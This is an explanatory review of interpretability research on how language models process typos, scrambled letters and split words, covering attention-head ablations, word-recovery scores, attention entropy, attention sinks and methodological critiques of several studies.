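In both English studies, Llama models lost accuracy on ARC-Easy when the text was split into single characters. Llama 3.2 3B lost 35.8 points in Yang and colleagues' test, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.5 in Zheng and colleagues' test, though the models are from different releases and the test conditions may have differed. Model family matters more than size. Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 both have 7 billion parameters, but in the same test Qwen lost 3.6 points and OLMo lost 49.

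## Misspelt and scrambled words

Joining the pieces of a word is not enough when the letters are wrong. Joining "you" and "neg" only gives "youneg", and the model needs more information, either from the letters or from the context, to recover "young".

### One head in Llama 3.2 1B

*Tracing Typos in LLMs*, a small independent project, tested individual heads in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers with 32 heads each. The researcher noticed on attention maps that head 3 in layer 0 moves information between pieces of the same word. When asked what "comptuer" means, the model answered that it means a computer, a machine for calculations. After the researcher set the head's output to zero, the model answered that the word is a verb meaning "to be a part of something". Switching off the head had no noticeable effect on text without typos.

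The researcher then switched off each of the 512 heads, one at a time. The first test used sentences with typos, each followed by a corrected copy, and measured the loss, which is how badly the model predicts a text. Switching off head 3 changed the loss the most, but several other heads also mattered. One was an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Such a head helps the model repeat any sentence, with or without typos. The loss also covers the sentence with typos, so it partly depends on how well the model predicts the typos themselves.

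The second test avoided both problems by using single words in the format "incorrect: ewather, correct:" and measuring the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before softmax.

logit difference = logit of the correct word − logit of the misspelt word's first token

The tokenizer splits "ewather" into "ew" and "ather". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "weather" a logit of 12 and "ew" a logit of 9. The difference of 3 makes "weather" about 20 times as likely as "ew". If switching off a head changes the logits to 10 and 11, the difference is −1, and the model is more likely to repeat the misspelling than to correct it.

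By this measure, only head 3 had a large effect. Another induction head, in layer 13, ranked second, presumably because some tokens repeat in this format. Removing the first few MLP layers also hurt performance a lot, but it hurts every other task too, so the test can't show whether those layers help with correction in particular.

### What the head copies

If head 3 copies the earlier piece of the word, the logit lens should show "ew" in the head's output at "ather". The top ten tokens instead included "Weld", "jur", "wrap", "wallet" and "Warrior", and eight of the ten started with "w". In most of the samples, the top tokens started with the last letter of the previous piece. The researcher took this as a sign that the head copies some of the earlier piece's meaning.

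The evidence for this is thin. The ten logits range only from 0.145 to 0.106, so softmax would make the tenth token 96% as likely as the first, and the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. The "w" is also ambiguous. Every word in the main test had its first two letters swapped, so the "w" in "ewather" is both the last letter of the first piece and the first letter of "weather". The head might pass on how the piece ends, or something closer to the corrected word. Testing words with typos in the middle would distinguish these two possibilities.

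### How much a single ablation shows

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined how such a test can go wrong, using a task in which GPT-2 small repeats a list of words. In GPT-2, the outputs of all the heads in a layer pass through one matrix that mixes them before they reach the residual stream. Setting a slice of the output to zero after this step removes a little of every head instead of all of one. Huang compared this mistaken version with the correct one, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The description of the typo project fits either version, but the mistaken one would be unlikely to single out the head that the researcher had already noticed on attention maps.

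Heads in early layers may also matter for almost every task. Four of Huang's five most important heads were in the first two layers. They had a much larger effect than other heads from the same layers, but a rerun with more examples did not reliably show that they mattered more for copying words than for arithmetic. Removing head 3 in Llama did not visibly affect clean text, which is informal evidence that its role is more specific.

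However, clean text consists mostly of whole words. The project did not test correctly spelt words split into unusual pieces, such as "we" and "ather", so head 3 may only join the pieces while later components correct the spelling. Busigin and Pinter describe a similar division of labour between attention and MLP layers for correctly spelt words.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found no such dependence on particular heads in a small transformer trained on number sequences and tested with some numbers missing or wrong. Switching off four, six or all eight heads in a single layer hardly changed accuracy. This doesn't contradict the Llama result, because each number was one token and the model had no subwords to merge. The figures are also averages over layers, so one layer could still matter.

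The result for head 3 has other limits. It comes from one model and, in the main test, one kind of typo. The researcher used only words that the model could already correct. A backup head may also have hidden another head's contribution. The prompts contain almost no context, which the model might otherwise have used to recover the word.

### Scrambled letters with and without context

*Word Form Matters* varies spelling and context separately. The researchers prepared 7,556 samples from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions, and chose a word in each that has at least ten letters and is normally a single token. They either left the word intact or shuffled a continuous stretch covering 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the letters between the first and the last. At 50%, "relationship" becomes "relatinioshp". They also kept 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the other words and replaced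 the rest with underscores, which gives 25 combinations of spelling and context.

SemRecScore, their measure of how well the model recovers the word, is the cosine similarity, at a given layer, between the vector at the last piece of the scrambled word and the vector at the original word's single token. Both words are usually placed in a sentence. Busigin and Pinter's canonicity uses the same formula.

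The researchers tested instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. For scrambled words, the score starts low and generally rises with depth. By the last layer, words with a quarter of their inner letters scrambled reach what the researchers call near-perfect reconstruction, while fully scrambled words score only 0.5. But the researchers also put the gap between the two at 30%, which would imply a score of only 0.7 or 0.8 for the lightly scrambled words.

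Removing context made almost no difference. For lightly scrambled words, the curves for all five levels of context nearly coincide, with a slight drop only when no other words remain. They also nearly coincide for fully scrambled words, where context should be most useful. Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models showed the same patterns. The researchers conclude that models rely mainly on word form.

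Only in the largest model did the score for heavily scrambled words fall again in the later layers. The researchers suggest that larger models treat such words as unrelated to the original, but the experiment does not show what the model interpreted them as.

To check that the score reflects the model's behaviour, the researchers compared versions of the same word scrambled to different degrees. The version with the lower score should also lead to next-token predictions further from those for the original word. This held more often as the difference in scrambling grew, and almost always for the largest difference. But the largest difference is between a fully scrambled word and the unscrambled one, which matches the original by definition, so this result was almost guaranteed. The smaller differences, where the pattern held less often, are a better test of the score.

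### When the letters are enough

The words in this experiment may hardly need context to be identified. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) counted the English words that become indistinguishable from another word when the order of their inner letters is ignored, such as "form" and "from". They found only 1,372 among the roughly 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus. Some of these are very common, so together they account for about 2.5 million of the corpus's roughly 100 million words. Most words of ten letters or more presumably can't be confused with another word in this way, so their letters alone are enough to identify them.

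When the letters fit more than one word, context usually shows which is meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid each ambiguous word and had BERT, a model that uses the text on both sides of a gap, choose between the candidates. BERT preferred the right one in 96.6% of about 2.55 million sentences. This may overstate the value of context, because the surrounding words were intact and always choosing the more common word would probably score well too. Still, pairs such as "form" and "from" would test context much better than "relationship", and a minimum length of ten letters excludes almost all such pairs.

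SemRecScore also reflects only the context before the scrambled word. In a left-to-right model, the words after "relatinioshp" cannot affect the vector at its last piece, so the score stays the same whether the researchers keep those words or replace them with underscores.

### Heads that attend to the scrambled word

To study how the models use word form, the researchers added up the attention weights from the last piece of the scrambled word to all of its pieces, including itself:

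AttentionSelf = the sum of *A*ₕ(last piece, *t*) over all heads *h* and all pieces *t* of the word

*A*ₕ is the attention weight in head *h*. The total attention weight grew with the degree of scrambling in every layer. In the 1B and 3B models, this total rose and fell repeatedly with depth. In the 3B model, this pattern was much the same without any context.

The researchers then calculated the sum for each head separately and picked out the heads with consistently high values on a heatmap. They name these in the 1B model:

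| Layer | Heads | Attention to the word |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 and 3 | High only when the letters are scrambled |
| Middle layers | 12 and 26 | Account for most of the rise and fall |
| Last | 14, 24 and 25 | High whether or not the letters are scrambled |

With more scrambling, more heads attended strongly to the word, but the heads that already did so stayed the same. The larger models also had such heads.

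Part of this growth comes from how the measure is calculated. Each head adds one weight to the sum for an unscrambled word, which is a single token, but one weight per piece for a scrambled word. A head that always gave 5% of its weight to each of the last 20 tokens would therefore score 0.05 for a whole word and 0.20 for a word in four pieces, with no change in its behaviour. Heavier scrambling probably splits words into more pieces. Comparing scrambled words with correct words split into the same number of pieces, as Tsuji and colleagues did for typos, would remove this effect.

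The ablation project makes the result for the first layer more convincing. If both studies count heads from zero, head 3 in the first layer is also the head that mattered for correcting typos in that project. The ablation project identified it by switching heads off, while the other study used attention weights on different text. Head 2 also attended to scrambled words, but switching it off had no large effect. Either it contributes little despite its high attention weights, or another head can replace it.

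The last layer has a similar overlap in head 14, which *Word Form Matters* lists as sensitive to word form and *Tracing Typos in LLMs* identifies as an induction head. For an unscrambled word, AttentionSelf measures only how strongly a token attends to itself, which is weak evidence that a head processes the word's form.

The typoglycemia study compared parts of each layer in the 1B model but did not switch off any of these heads. It found that attention outputs raised SemRecScore in the early layers, while MLP outputs often lowered it slightly. The researchers attribute this to MLP layers being unable to merge pieces at different positions. But Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments suggest that an MLP layer combines the pieces once attention has brought them together.

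The models attended to scrambled words in the same way with or without context. The researchers contrast this with earlier studies, which found that people turn to context when a word's form is not enough. However, the researchers did not test people themselves, and they compare people's reading behaviour with the models' attention weights. Sperduti and Moreo also note that scrambling makes words somewhat harder for people to read.

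### Six kinds of damage in GPT-2

An error can change how heads treat the rest of the text as well as the damaged word. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared keyboard typos, which replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key, with five other kinds of damage. They applied each to 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen 2.5 models.

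They examined individual heads only in the smallest GPT-2, which has 144. For each head, they measured the change in entropy, a measure of how widely the attention weights spread. Divided by its maximum, it runs from 0 (all weight on one position) to 1 (equal weight everywhere). They also scored every head on four functions:

- attending to the previous token
- attending to an earlier copy of the same token (duplicate)
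- attending to the token that followed an earlier copy (induction)
- making the model more likely to output the token it attends to (copying)

The last four columns of the table give the rank correlation between each score and the change in entropy at 30% damage. A positive number means heads with a high score tended to spread their attention more than other heads.

| Damage | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% | Previous token | Duplicate | Induction | Copying |
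|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 | −0.22 | −0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 | −0.47 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 | −0.36 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | −0.20 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 | −0.67 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.25 |

The loss on undamaged text was 3.92. A 5% typo rate is not comparable to a 5% random-token rate, though typos seem far more harmful at that level. If each letter has a 5% chance of a typo, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one. At 30% per letter, that chance rises to 83%.

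The loss is also a poor measure of how well the model understands the text, because it includes the difficulty of predicting the errors themselves. When damage increased from 30% to 50%, the loss for typos fell from 7.19 to 6.96, although the text had surely not become easier to read.

Induction heads showed the clearest change under typos, likely because they depend on exact repeats. If a passage mentions "Lovelace" twice and one mention has a typo, the head may fail to match them and spread its attention more widely. But the correlation of 0.31 is weak, accounting for about 10% of the variation in ranks, and it was about twice as strong when the researchers shuffled the tokens.

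The correlations don't show how much any head changed. If every head spread its attention more, a negative correlation for previous-token heads could mean that they changed the least. The relationships also varied considerably between layers. None of the four scores identifies subword-merging heads, which are the most likely to respond to a word split into pieces. The typo heads that Tsuji and colleagues selected by their response to typos are a more direct test.

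Chan and colleagues also used activation patching, but only for random and shuffled tokens. The method needs the same number of tokens in both runs, and typos usually change that number, so the study has no comparable causal evidence for typos. Restoring a head's clean output tended to reduce the loss more if the head had a higher copying score, with correlations of 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones. This held after the researchers controlled for the head's layer and the size of its weights.

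Neither model family was consistently more sensitive to typos. At 5% typos, the loss rose about 0.1 more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models, but at 30% it rose about 0.5 less. These comparisons are rough because the two families use different tokenizers.

### Context after the damaged word

None of these designs can show whether a model reinterprets a damaged word after reading further. The ablation prompts don't put the word in a sentence, and SemRecScore measures a position that later words cannot affect. Entropy does reflect changes across the whole text, but a head might spread its attention either because it is using the context to compensate for the damage or because what it normally attends to is missing.

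Garg and Beck shuffled the inner letters of words in science questions, general-knowledge questions and reading passages, then tested five instruction-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on them. Shuffling the letters lowered accuracy less than deleting or replacing the words, so the models evidently got some information from the scrambled letters.

The researchers then used activation patching to restore vectors from the undamaged run. Restoring the damaged positions had the largest effect on the correct answer in the early layers, but restoring the undamaged positions mattered more in later layers. By then, the effects of an error have spread to the rest of the text, so measuring only at the damaged word misses them. Some of this spread is inevitable, since information must reach the last position before the model can answer. The experiment shows where the relevant information is,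 but not whether the model used context to work out the word.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested the effects of attention patterns separately from those of the content that attention copies. Typos in 10% of the words in school mathematics problems lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 34 percentage points. Giving the model the attention pattern from the clean text while leaving the damaged tokens in place lowered accuracy further, by 41% of that loss. Restoring the original token embeddings instead recovered 56% of the loss, and restoring both recovered 71%.

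The researchers' explanation is that attending to the right tokens does not help if the content retrieved from them is wrong. The attention pattern from the clean text may also be inadequate, because when the correctly spelt word is a single token, no head has to join its pieces. That pattern would therefore not bring together the pieces of the misspelt word.

How much a typo matters depends on whether the rest of the text can make up for it. In a further experiment with four models, Zhu and colleagues swapped neighbouring characters either in the relevant part of a problem or in an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Accuracy fell by 21 points when the typos were in the relevant part and by 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error, when they were in the irrelevant sentence. Of the problems that the models had solved without typos, they failed 77% when a typo was in a number and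 33% otherwise. Not all of these failures are reading errors. Swapping the digits of "15" gives "51", and if the problem mentions the number only once, neither a model nor a person could know that it was wrong.

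## Heads that spread their attention widely

When the letters of a damaged word are not enough to identify it, the model has to rely on the surrounding text, and some heads draw on that text very evenly. A head that gives equal weight to *n* positions outputs the average of their value vectors:

result = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Averaging value vectors keeps what they have in common and shrinks what is particular to any one of them. Suppose a passage about sailing has 100 tokens. Every value vector has a 1 in the entry for "sea", and only the vector for "anchor" has a 1 in a second entry, where the others have 0. The average has 1 in the first entry but only 0.01 in the second. Later layers can easily use the topic of the passage, but they get very little information about any single word. They also get no information about the order of the tokens beyond what the value vectors already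 hold, because the average of a set of vectors doesn't depend on their order.

### Measuring the spread

The usual measure of spread is entropy. For attention weights *p*, in bits, it is

H(*p*) = the sum of *p*ⱼ × log₂(1 ÷ *p*ⱼ) over all positions *j*

Entropy is 0 when all the weight is on one token and reaches its maximum, log₂ *n*, when all *n* tokens have equal weight. Tsuji and colleagues instead measure how far the weights are from even attention, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This equals log₂ *n* − H(*p*), so it tends to grow with the length of the text. To reduce this effect, they divide it by its maximum:

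normalized divergence = (log₂ *n* − H(*p*)) ÷ log₂ *n*

A score of 0 means the head attends equally to all tokens, and 1 means it attends to a single token. With eight tokens, log₂ *n* is 3. If a head puts half its weight on one token and spreads the rest evenly, each of the other seven gets 1/14. The entropy is ½ × log₂ 2 + ½ × log₂ 14 = 2.40, and the score is (3 − 2.40) ÷ 3 = 0.20.

| Weights on eight tokens | Entropy (bits) | Normalized divergence |
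|---|---|---|
| 1/8 on each | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1/2 on one, 1/14 on each of the others | 2.40 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 on each of two | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 9/10 on one, 1/70 on each of the others | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All on one | 0 | 1 |

A head can score 0.20, which sounds close to even, while giving one token seven times the weight of any other. Text length still affects the score. In a text of 1,024 tokens, putting half the weight on one token and spreading the rest evenly gives 0.40. Neither measure depends on where the weight goes, so a head that attends evenly to its eight nearest neighbours scores the same as one that attends evenly to eight tokens scattered across a long document.

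### Broad heads in BERT and dense heads in translation

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) calculated the average attention entropy of each of BERT's 144 heads on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, attended very broadly, typically giving no word more than 10% of their attention. Clark and colleagues describe the output of such a head as roughly a "bag-of-vectors" representation of the sentence.

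They also found broad attention in the last layer, from the special token that BERT places before every text. The average entropy of that attention was 3.89 in natural-log units, the same as if it were spread evenly over about 49 tokens. A plausible explanation is that, during training, BERT used the vector at that position to judge whether two passages belonged together, which requires information from both. The researchers gave no comparable evidence of what the broad heads in the lower layers are for, and they did not switch any of them off.

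In the translation model that Correia and colleagues trained with α-entmax, many heads gave some weight to every token although they could have become sparse. When the researchers instead fixed α at 1.5 for all heads, these fully dense heads disappeared. The translation scores give little support to their suggestion that a model with only sparse heads may be at a disadvantage. Learned α scored higher than the fixed value on two of the four datasets, by 1.04 and 0.07 BLEU points, and lower on the other two, by 0.39 and 0.21.

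Heads in the decoder, the part that writes the translation, tended to be denser than those in the encoder. Correia and colleagues speculate that this is because a decoder head can use only past tokens, so it has fewer available and would lose too much by ignoring many of them.

A dense head can still focus on a single token. One head in the first encoder layer learned an α of 1.05, almost the same as softmax, so it gave nearly every token some weight. But at question words such as "what", it put an average of 99.5% of its weight on the question mark at the end of the sentence. Density only counts the tokens with nonzero weight, while entropy also depends on the size of the weights.

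### Attention sinks

In many current models, most heads put much of their weight on the first token of the text, even if it means nothing. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. This can effectively switch a head off, because the first token has a very short value vector and the head copies little from it. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the token's key vector is also unusually short, but the token still gets high attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

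Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text token. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start token the smallest, so the head is in effect switched off most of the time.

Sinks are more common in larger models. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention weight on average. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version.

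BERT's separator tokens seem to have a similar role. In layers 6 to 10, they received more than half of all attention, whereas attention spread evenly across tokens would have given them about 1/64. The separators could collect very little from the text, because heads at the separators' positions gave over 90% of their weight to the separators themselves. This counts against the possibility, which Clark and colleagues considered, that separators collect a summary of the text for other heads to read.

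An attention sink can make a broad head look focused. Suppose a head attends to 128 tokens, putting 80% of its weight on the first and spreading the other 20% evenly. Its normalized divergence is 0.70. But if the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head effectively copies an even average of the other 127 tokens, and an even spread of attention over those tokens would score 0.

Changes in the score are just as easy to misread. If the same head moves 20% of its weight from the first token to a single word, its score falls from 0.70 to 0.61. That drop would be read as broader attention, even though the head has started to focus on one word. The entropy changes that Chan and colleagues measured in GPT-2 under typos could be misread in the same way, because GPT-2 also has sinks.

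One remedy is to leave out the sink and rescale the other weights, but this is safe only if the sink contributes nothing. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), a study of vision models, points out that the same attention pattern can mean that a head is inactive or that it is copying useful information from one token to many positions. Telling these cases apart requires examining the value vectors.

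### What broad heads do in current language models

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) propose that left-to-right models mix information broadly in the early layers, mostly stop mixing in the middle, and refine their predictions at the end. They averaged each head's attention entropy over all positions and found scores above 0.7 in the early layers. The broad phase covers only the first layer in some models and about a fifth of the network in others. Heads that merge subwords are also in the early layers, so the model seems to collect word pieces and general context at about the same depth.

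The scores fall sharply where sinks form. Because the scores include attention to the first token, this fall shows that heads shift their weight to the sink, but it doesn't show that they copy their remaining content from fewer tokens. In the last layers, for example, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe attention as local, yet *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports that entropy rises again as the sinks weaken.

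Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, surveyed all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Oskin excluded attention sinks, which received 60% of the total weight. Of the rest, about half went to tokens within 64 tokens of the current position, 18% to content words further back and 17% to function words further back. Oskin also sorted the weight into twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attending to the previous token. For the median head, the most common kind accounted for only 23% of the weight, so most heads combine several kinds of behaviour.

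The most useful long-distance attention in this survey was narrow. Oskin used half of the novels to pick out sixteen heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current word, then tested them on the other half. Copying the word that followed that earlier occurrence predicted the model's next token better than any rule that didn't use attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) suggests that information about a topic can spread in a similar way. It found components in Llama 3.1 8B that attend from every later token in a sentence to a few keywords, such as words about the presidency. A model can therefore keep track of the topic without averaging over the whole text.

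*Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) identified four heads in Qwen3-0.6B whose entropy stayed high across eleven tasks. All four are in the first two layers. On sample problems, these heads attended to relevant tokens throughout the text, while low-entropy heads attended to tokens near the current position. This evidence comes only from attention maps. Average entropy can also mislead, because *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) found that some heads have almost no entropy at any position, while the entropy of others varies greatly from one position to the next.

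*Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by how far their attention reached and removed either the top or the bottom quarter. Removing the far-reaching heads reduced performance more, especially when the relevant evidence was far from the gap the model had to fill. But diffusion models fill gaps using text on both sides, and a far-reaching head may still focus on a single token.

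### Does mixing dampen noise or spread it?

If a head averages over 100 tokens and one is corrupted, the error in the average is a hundredth of the error in that token. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves more generally that, in a given transformer with softmax attention, changing one token other than the last changes the final position's output by at most a constant divided by the length of the text.

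The catch is that the error also reaches other positions, and later layers collect it again from there. Take a left-to-right model in which every head attends evenly to all available tokens, and ignore the residual stream and the MLP layers. An error of size 1 in the first token becomes 1/2 at the second position, 1/3 at the third and so on. The next layer averages these errors, many of which are much larger than 1/*n*:

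| Length of text | Error at the last position after one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.010 | 0.052 | 0.143 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.029 |

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove the corresponding limit for left-to-right transformers with *L* layers:

largest change at the last position ≤ *C* × (ln *n*)^(*L* − 1) ÷ *n*

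The constant *C* depends on the model. They also prove that uniform averaging can produce an effect of this order, so no general limit could be much lower. An error therefore has less effect in a longer text, though additional layers of averaging restore some of that effect.

Neither theorem guarantees much at ordinary lengths, because *C* can be very large. If one token's attention score is 10 higher than all the others, softmax gives it 96% of the weight even among 1,000 tokens, so an error in that token affects the head's output at almost full strength. Insensitivity can also be harmful, because a model that ignores one wrong digit would also ignore one correct digit. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* uses its result to show that transformers must eventually fail at tasks where a single symbol determines the answer.

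Barbero and colleagues emphasize the risk of spreading. They limit how strongly a small change at one position can affect another by adding up all the paths between them:

sensitivity ≤ *C*^*L* × the sum over all paths of the product of the attention weights along each path

Here *C* is the largest amount by which any layer can magnify a change. If a path crosses between positions twice, with a weight of 0.3 each time, the product of its weights is 0.09. If a sink takes 80% of the weight and the rest shrinks in proportion, each crossing has a weight of 0.06 and the product is 0.0036. On this view, sinks protect the model from too much mixing. Consistent with this, when Barbero and colleagues trained small models, those trained on texts of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed many.

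They tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare. With the start-of-text token in place, the change had a limited effect on other positions. Without it, attention became much smoother and the change spread far more. This is a single example, and the synonym has the same number of tokens as the original word, so it's unclear whether a typo would have the same effect. Removing the start token may also damage the model in other ways. In one of their small models, which was always trained with that token, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

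*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found that the effect of replacing one token in BERT's input grew with depth until the last layer, even for replacements chosen to have as little effect as possible. However, the paper measured this effect as the absolute distance between vectors, which can also grow because the vectors get longer.

Sparse attention gives an error fewer paths to spread along. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) compares softmax, where the number of paths through *L* layers grows as *n*^*L* for *n* tokens, with α-entmax, where it grows as *s*^*L* if each head attends to at most *s* tokens. With 1,000 tokens, two layers and *s* = 10, softmax has a million paths and α-entmax has 100. But a corrupted token among the ten probably gets a larger share of the weight than it would among 1,000.

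Misspelt words can attract a lot of attention. Zhu and colleagues swapped neighbouring letters in 30% of words and found that the damaged tokens received 53% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B but only 17% in Llama 3.1 8B. Attention sinks could explain part of this difference, since any attention to the first token leaves less for the rest of the text.

The researchers then reduced attention to tokens whose vectors were far from the average, which they expected to include the damaged ones. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell by up to 31 points. They conclude that the model needs the damaged pieces to work out the intended words. That is plausible, because those pieces still contain most of the letters, but the test has a flaw. Each weight was multiplied by

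1 ÷ (1 + exp(λ*s*))

where *s* is the token's distance from the average and λ is 0.5 or 0.9. Even at a distance of zero, this halves the weight. It also nearly eliminates attention to the first token if that token is a sink, because its vector in the residual stream can be hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. Unless the researchers exempted the first token and rescaled the weights, much of the lost accuracy may have had nothing to do with the misspelt words.

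## Heads that respond to typos in ten language models

Heads that spread their attention widely could use the surrounding text to compensate for a misspelt word. Tsuji and colleagues looked for evidence of this in ten models: Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. They searched for typo heads, the heads whose spread of attention changes most when the input contains a typo. In every model, the strongest changes were towards more even attention, and they concluded that typo heads repair typos by considering the context widely. Their experiments only weakly support this conclusion, because the score is biased towards negative values and because switching the heads off did not specifically harm performance on misspelt text.

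### Naming a word from its definition

Naming a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", depends on vocabulary and needs little reasoning. Tsuji and colleagues started with 62,643 word-definition pairs from WordNet, a lexical database. For each model, they kept the 5,000 pairs whose answers it gave the highest probability, or 1,000 for the Llama models, because the smallest of these could not answer 5,000 correctly. This selection makes accuracy without typos 100%.

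They then inserted a random letter or digit into the tokens that mattered most for the answer. They identified these tokens by using the smallest model with the same tokenizer to calculate how strongly a small change to each token would affect the probability of the correct word. With two typos, "a young swan" might become "a youneg s5wan". A single typo lowered accuracy to between 69% (Llama 3.2 1B) and 96% (Qwen 2.5 32B), and larger models generally stayed more accurate.

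Context is a weaker clue here than the word's own letters, because the definitions are short and the typo is in an especially informative word.

A model can recognize a misspelt word and still give the wrong answer. Given "a thin porzridge (usually oatmeal or cornmeal)", Gemma 2 9B answered "porridge" instead of "gruel", so it must have recognized the misspelt word, since it spelled it correctly. For "a native or inhabitant of Srind", it answered "Sringi" instead of "Sindhi". Here it failed to recover the word, and the context could hardly have helped, because almost any place name would fit.

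### A control for the extra token

The split dataset controls for the extra token that a typo usually adds. For example, it matches the typo "you" and "neg" with the correctly spelled "y" and "oung". A head that responds to both versions is probably reacting to the split rather than to the wrong letters.

Other studies handle the extra tokens differently. Garg and Beck left out every example in which the typo changed the number of tokens, which also excludes typos like "youneg" that turn one token into two. Zhu and colleagues added neutral words to clean mathematics problems until they were as long as the misspelt ones. Llama 3.1 8B solved 66.2% of the padded problems, 64.2% of those with keyboard typos and 68.2% of those with swapped letters. With 500 problems, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Padding measures only the effect of length, while the split dataset includes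 the effect of cutting up a word.

Matching the number of pieces may not be enough. In another test by Zhu and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B solved 79% of mathematics problems with swapped letters and 91% of problems with errors typical of scanning software, although the scanning errors split the text into more pieces. This test of only 100 problems suggests that a random split may be much easier or harder to read than a typo with the same number of pieces.

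### How the score works

For each head, Tsuji and colleagues calculated the normalized divergence at every position in the prompt, where 0 means even attention and 1 means attention to a single token. They combined the values for all positions, averaged over all texts, and compared the three datasets:

Δ = score with typos − max(score on clean text, score on split text)

A positive Δ means that the head's attention is more concentrated for texts with typos than for either of the other kinds of text. Tsuji and colleagues interpret a negative Δ as a sign that the head attends more widely in response to typos. Their typo heads are those with the largest Δ in either direction.

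For example, on clean and split text, a head that attends to eight tokens might put 50% of its weight on one token and spread the rest evenly, which gives a score of 0.199. If a typo reduces that token's weight to 40%, the score falls to 0.115, so Δ is about −0.08.

The actual averages were much smaller. With one typo, the average Δ over all heads was between −0.003 and −0.005 in every model. In the eight-token example, a Δ of −0.004 corresponds to a fall from 50% to about 49.6%. With sixteen typos, which Tsuji and colleagues call unrealistically many, the averages were between −0.02 and −0.04.

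The values are small partly because the score averages over positions that a typo cannot affect. An earlier Japanese version of the work, 辻, 平岡 and colleagues (2025), *誤字に対する Transformerベース LLMのニューロンおよびヘッドの役割調査*, gives a full prompt with the definition "not refined or processed". "Processed" is the seventeenth of the prompt's 25 tokens. In a left-to-right model, a typo in that word cannot change attention at the first sixteen positions. If a head's score fell by 0.01 at each of the other nine positions, the average over the whole prompt would fall by only about 0.004.

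The score seems to be an average over positions, but the published formula adds up the values for all positions without dividing by their number, which would give longer prompts higher scores. Two details suggest that the researchers did divide. A Δ of 0.004 would be very small next to a sum over 25 or more positions. They also say they left the length of the value vectors out of the score because including it would not keep values between 0 and 1, a range that fits an average but not a sum.

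### Why negative scores are more likely

In all ten models, the most negative Δ was roughly ten times as large in magnitude as the most positive one. Tsuji and colleagues take this as evidence that heads recognize and fix typos by attending to the wider context rather than focusing on specific tokens.

However, Δ is positive only if the score with typos is higher than both of the others, and it is negative if that score is lower than either of them. If the three scores differed purely by chance, the score with typos would be the highest for a third of the heads, and Δ would be negative for the other two thirds.

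This also means that the split dataset does not work as a control for heads that spread their attention. These invented heads show the problem:

| What the head does | Clean | Split | Typo | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its attention only when there is a typo | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Spreads its attention whenever a word is in pieces | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.46 | −0.29 |
| Concentrates its attention only when there is a typo | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
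| Concentrates its attention whenever a word is in pieces | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The second head responds identically to a typo and a correctly spelt word split into pieces, yet it has by far the largest Δ. Comparison with the split dataset should have excluded it, as it does the fourth head. When the values are negative, comparing the typo score with the smaller of the other two scores would correct this.

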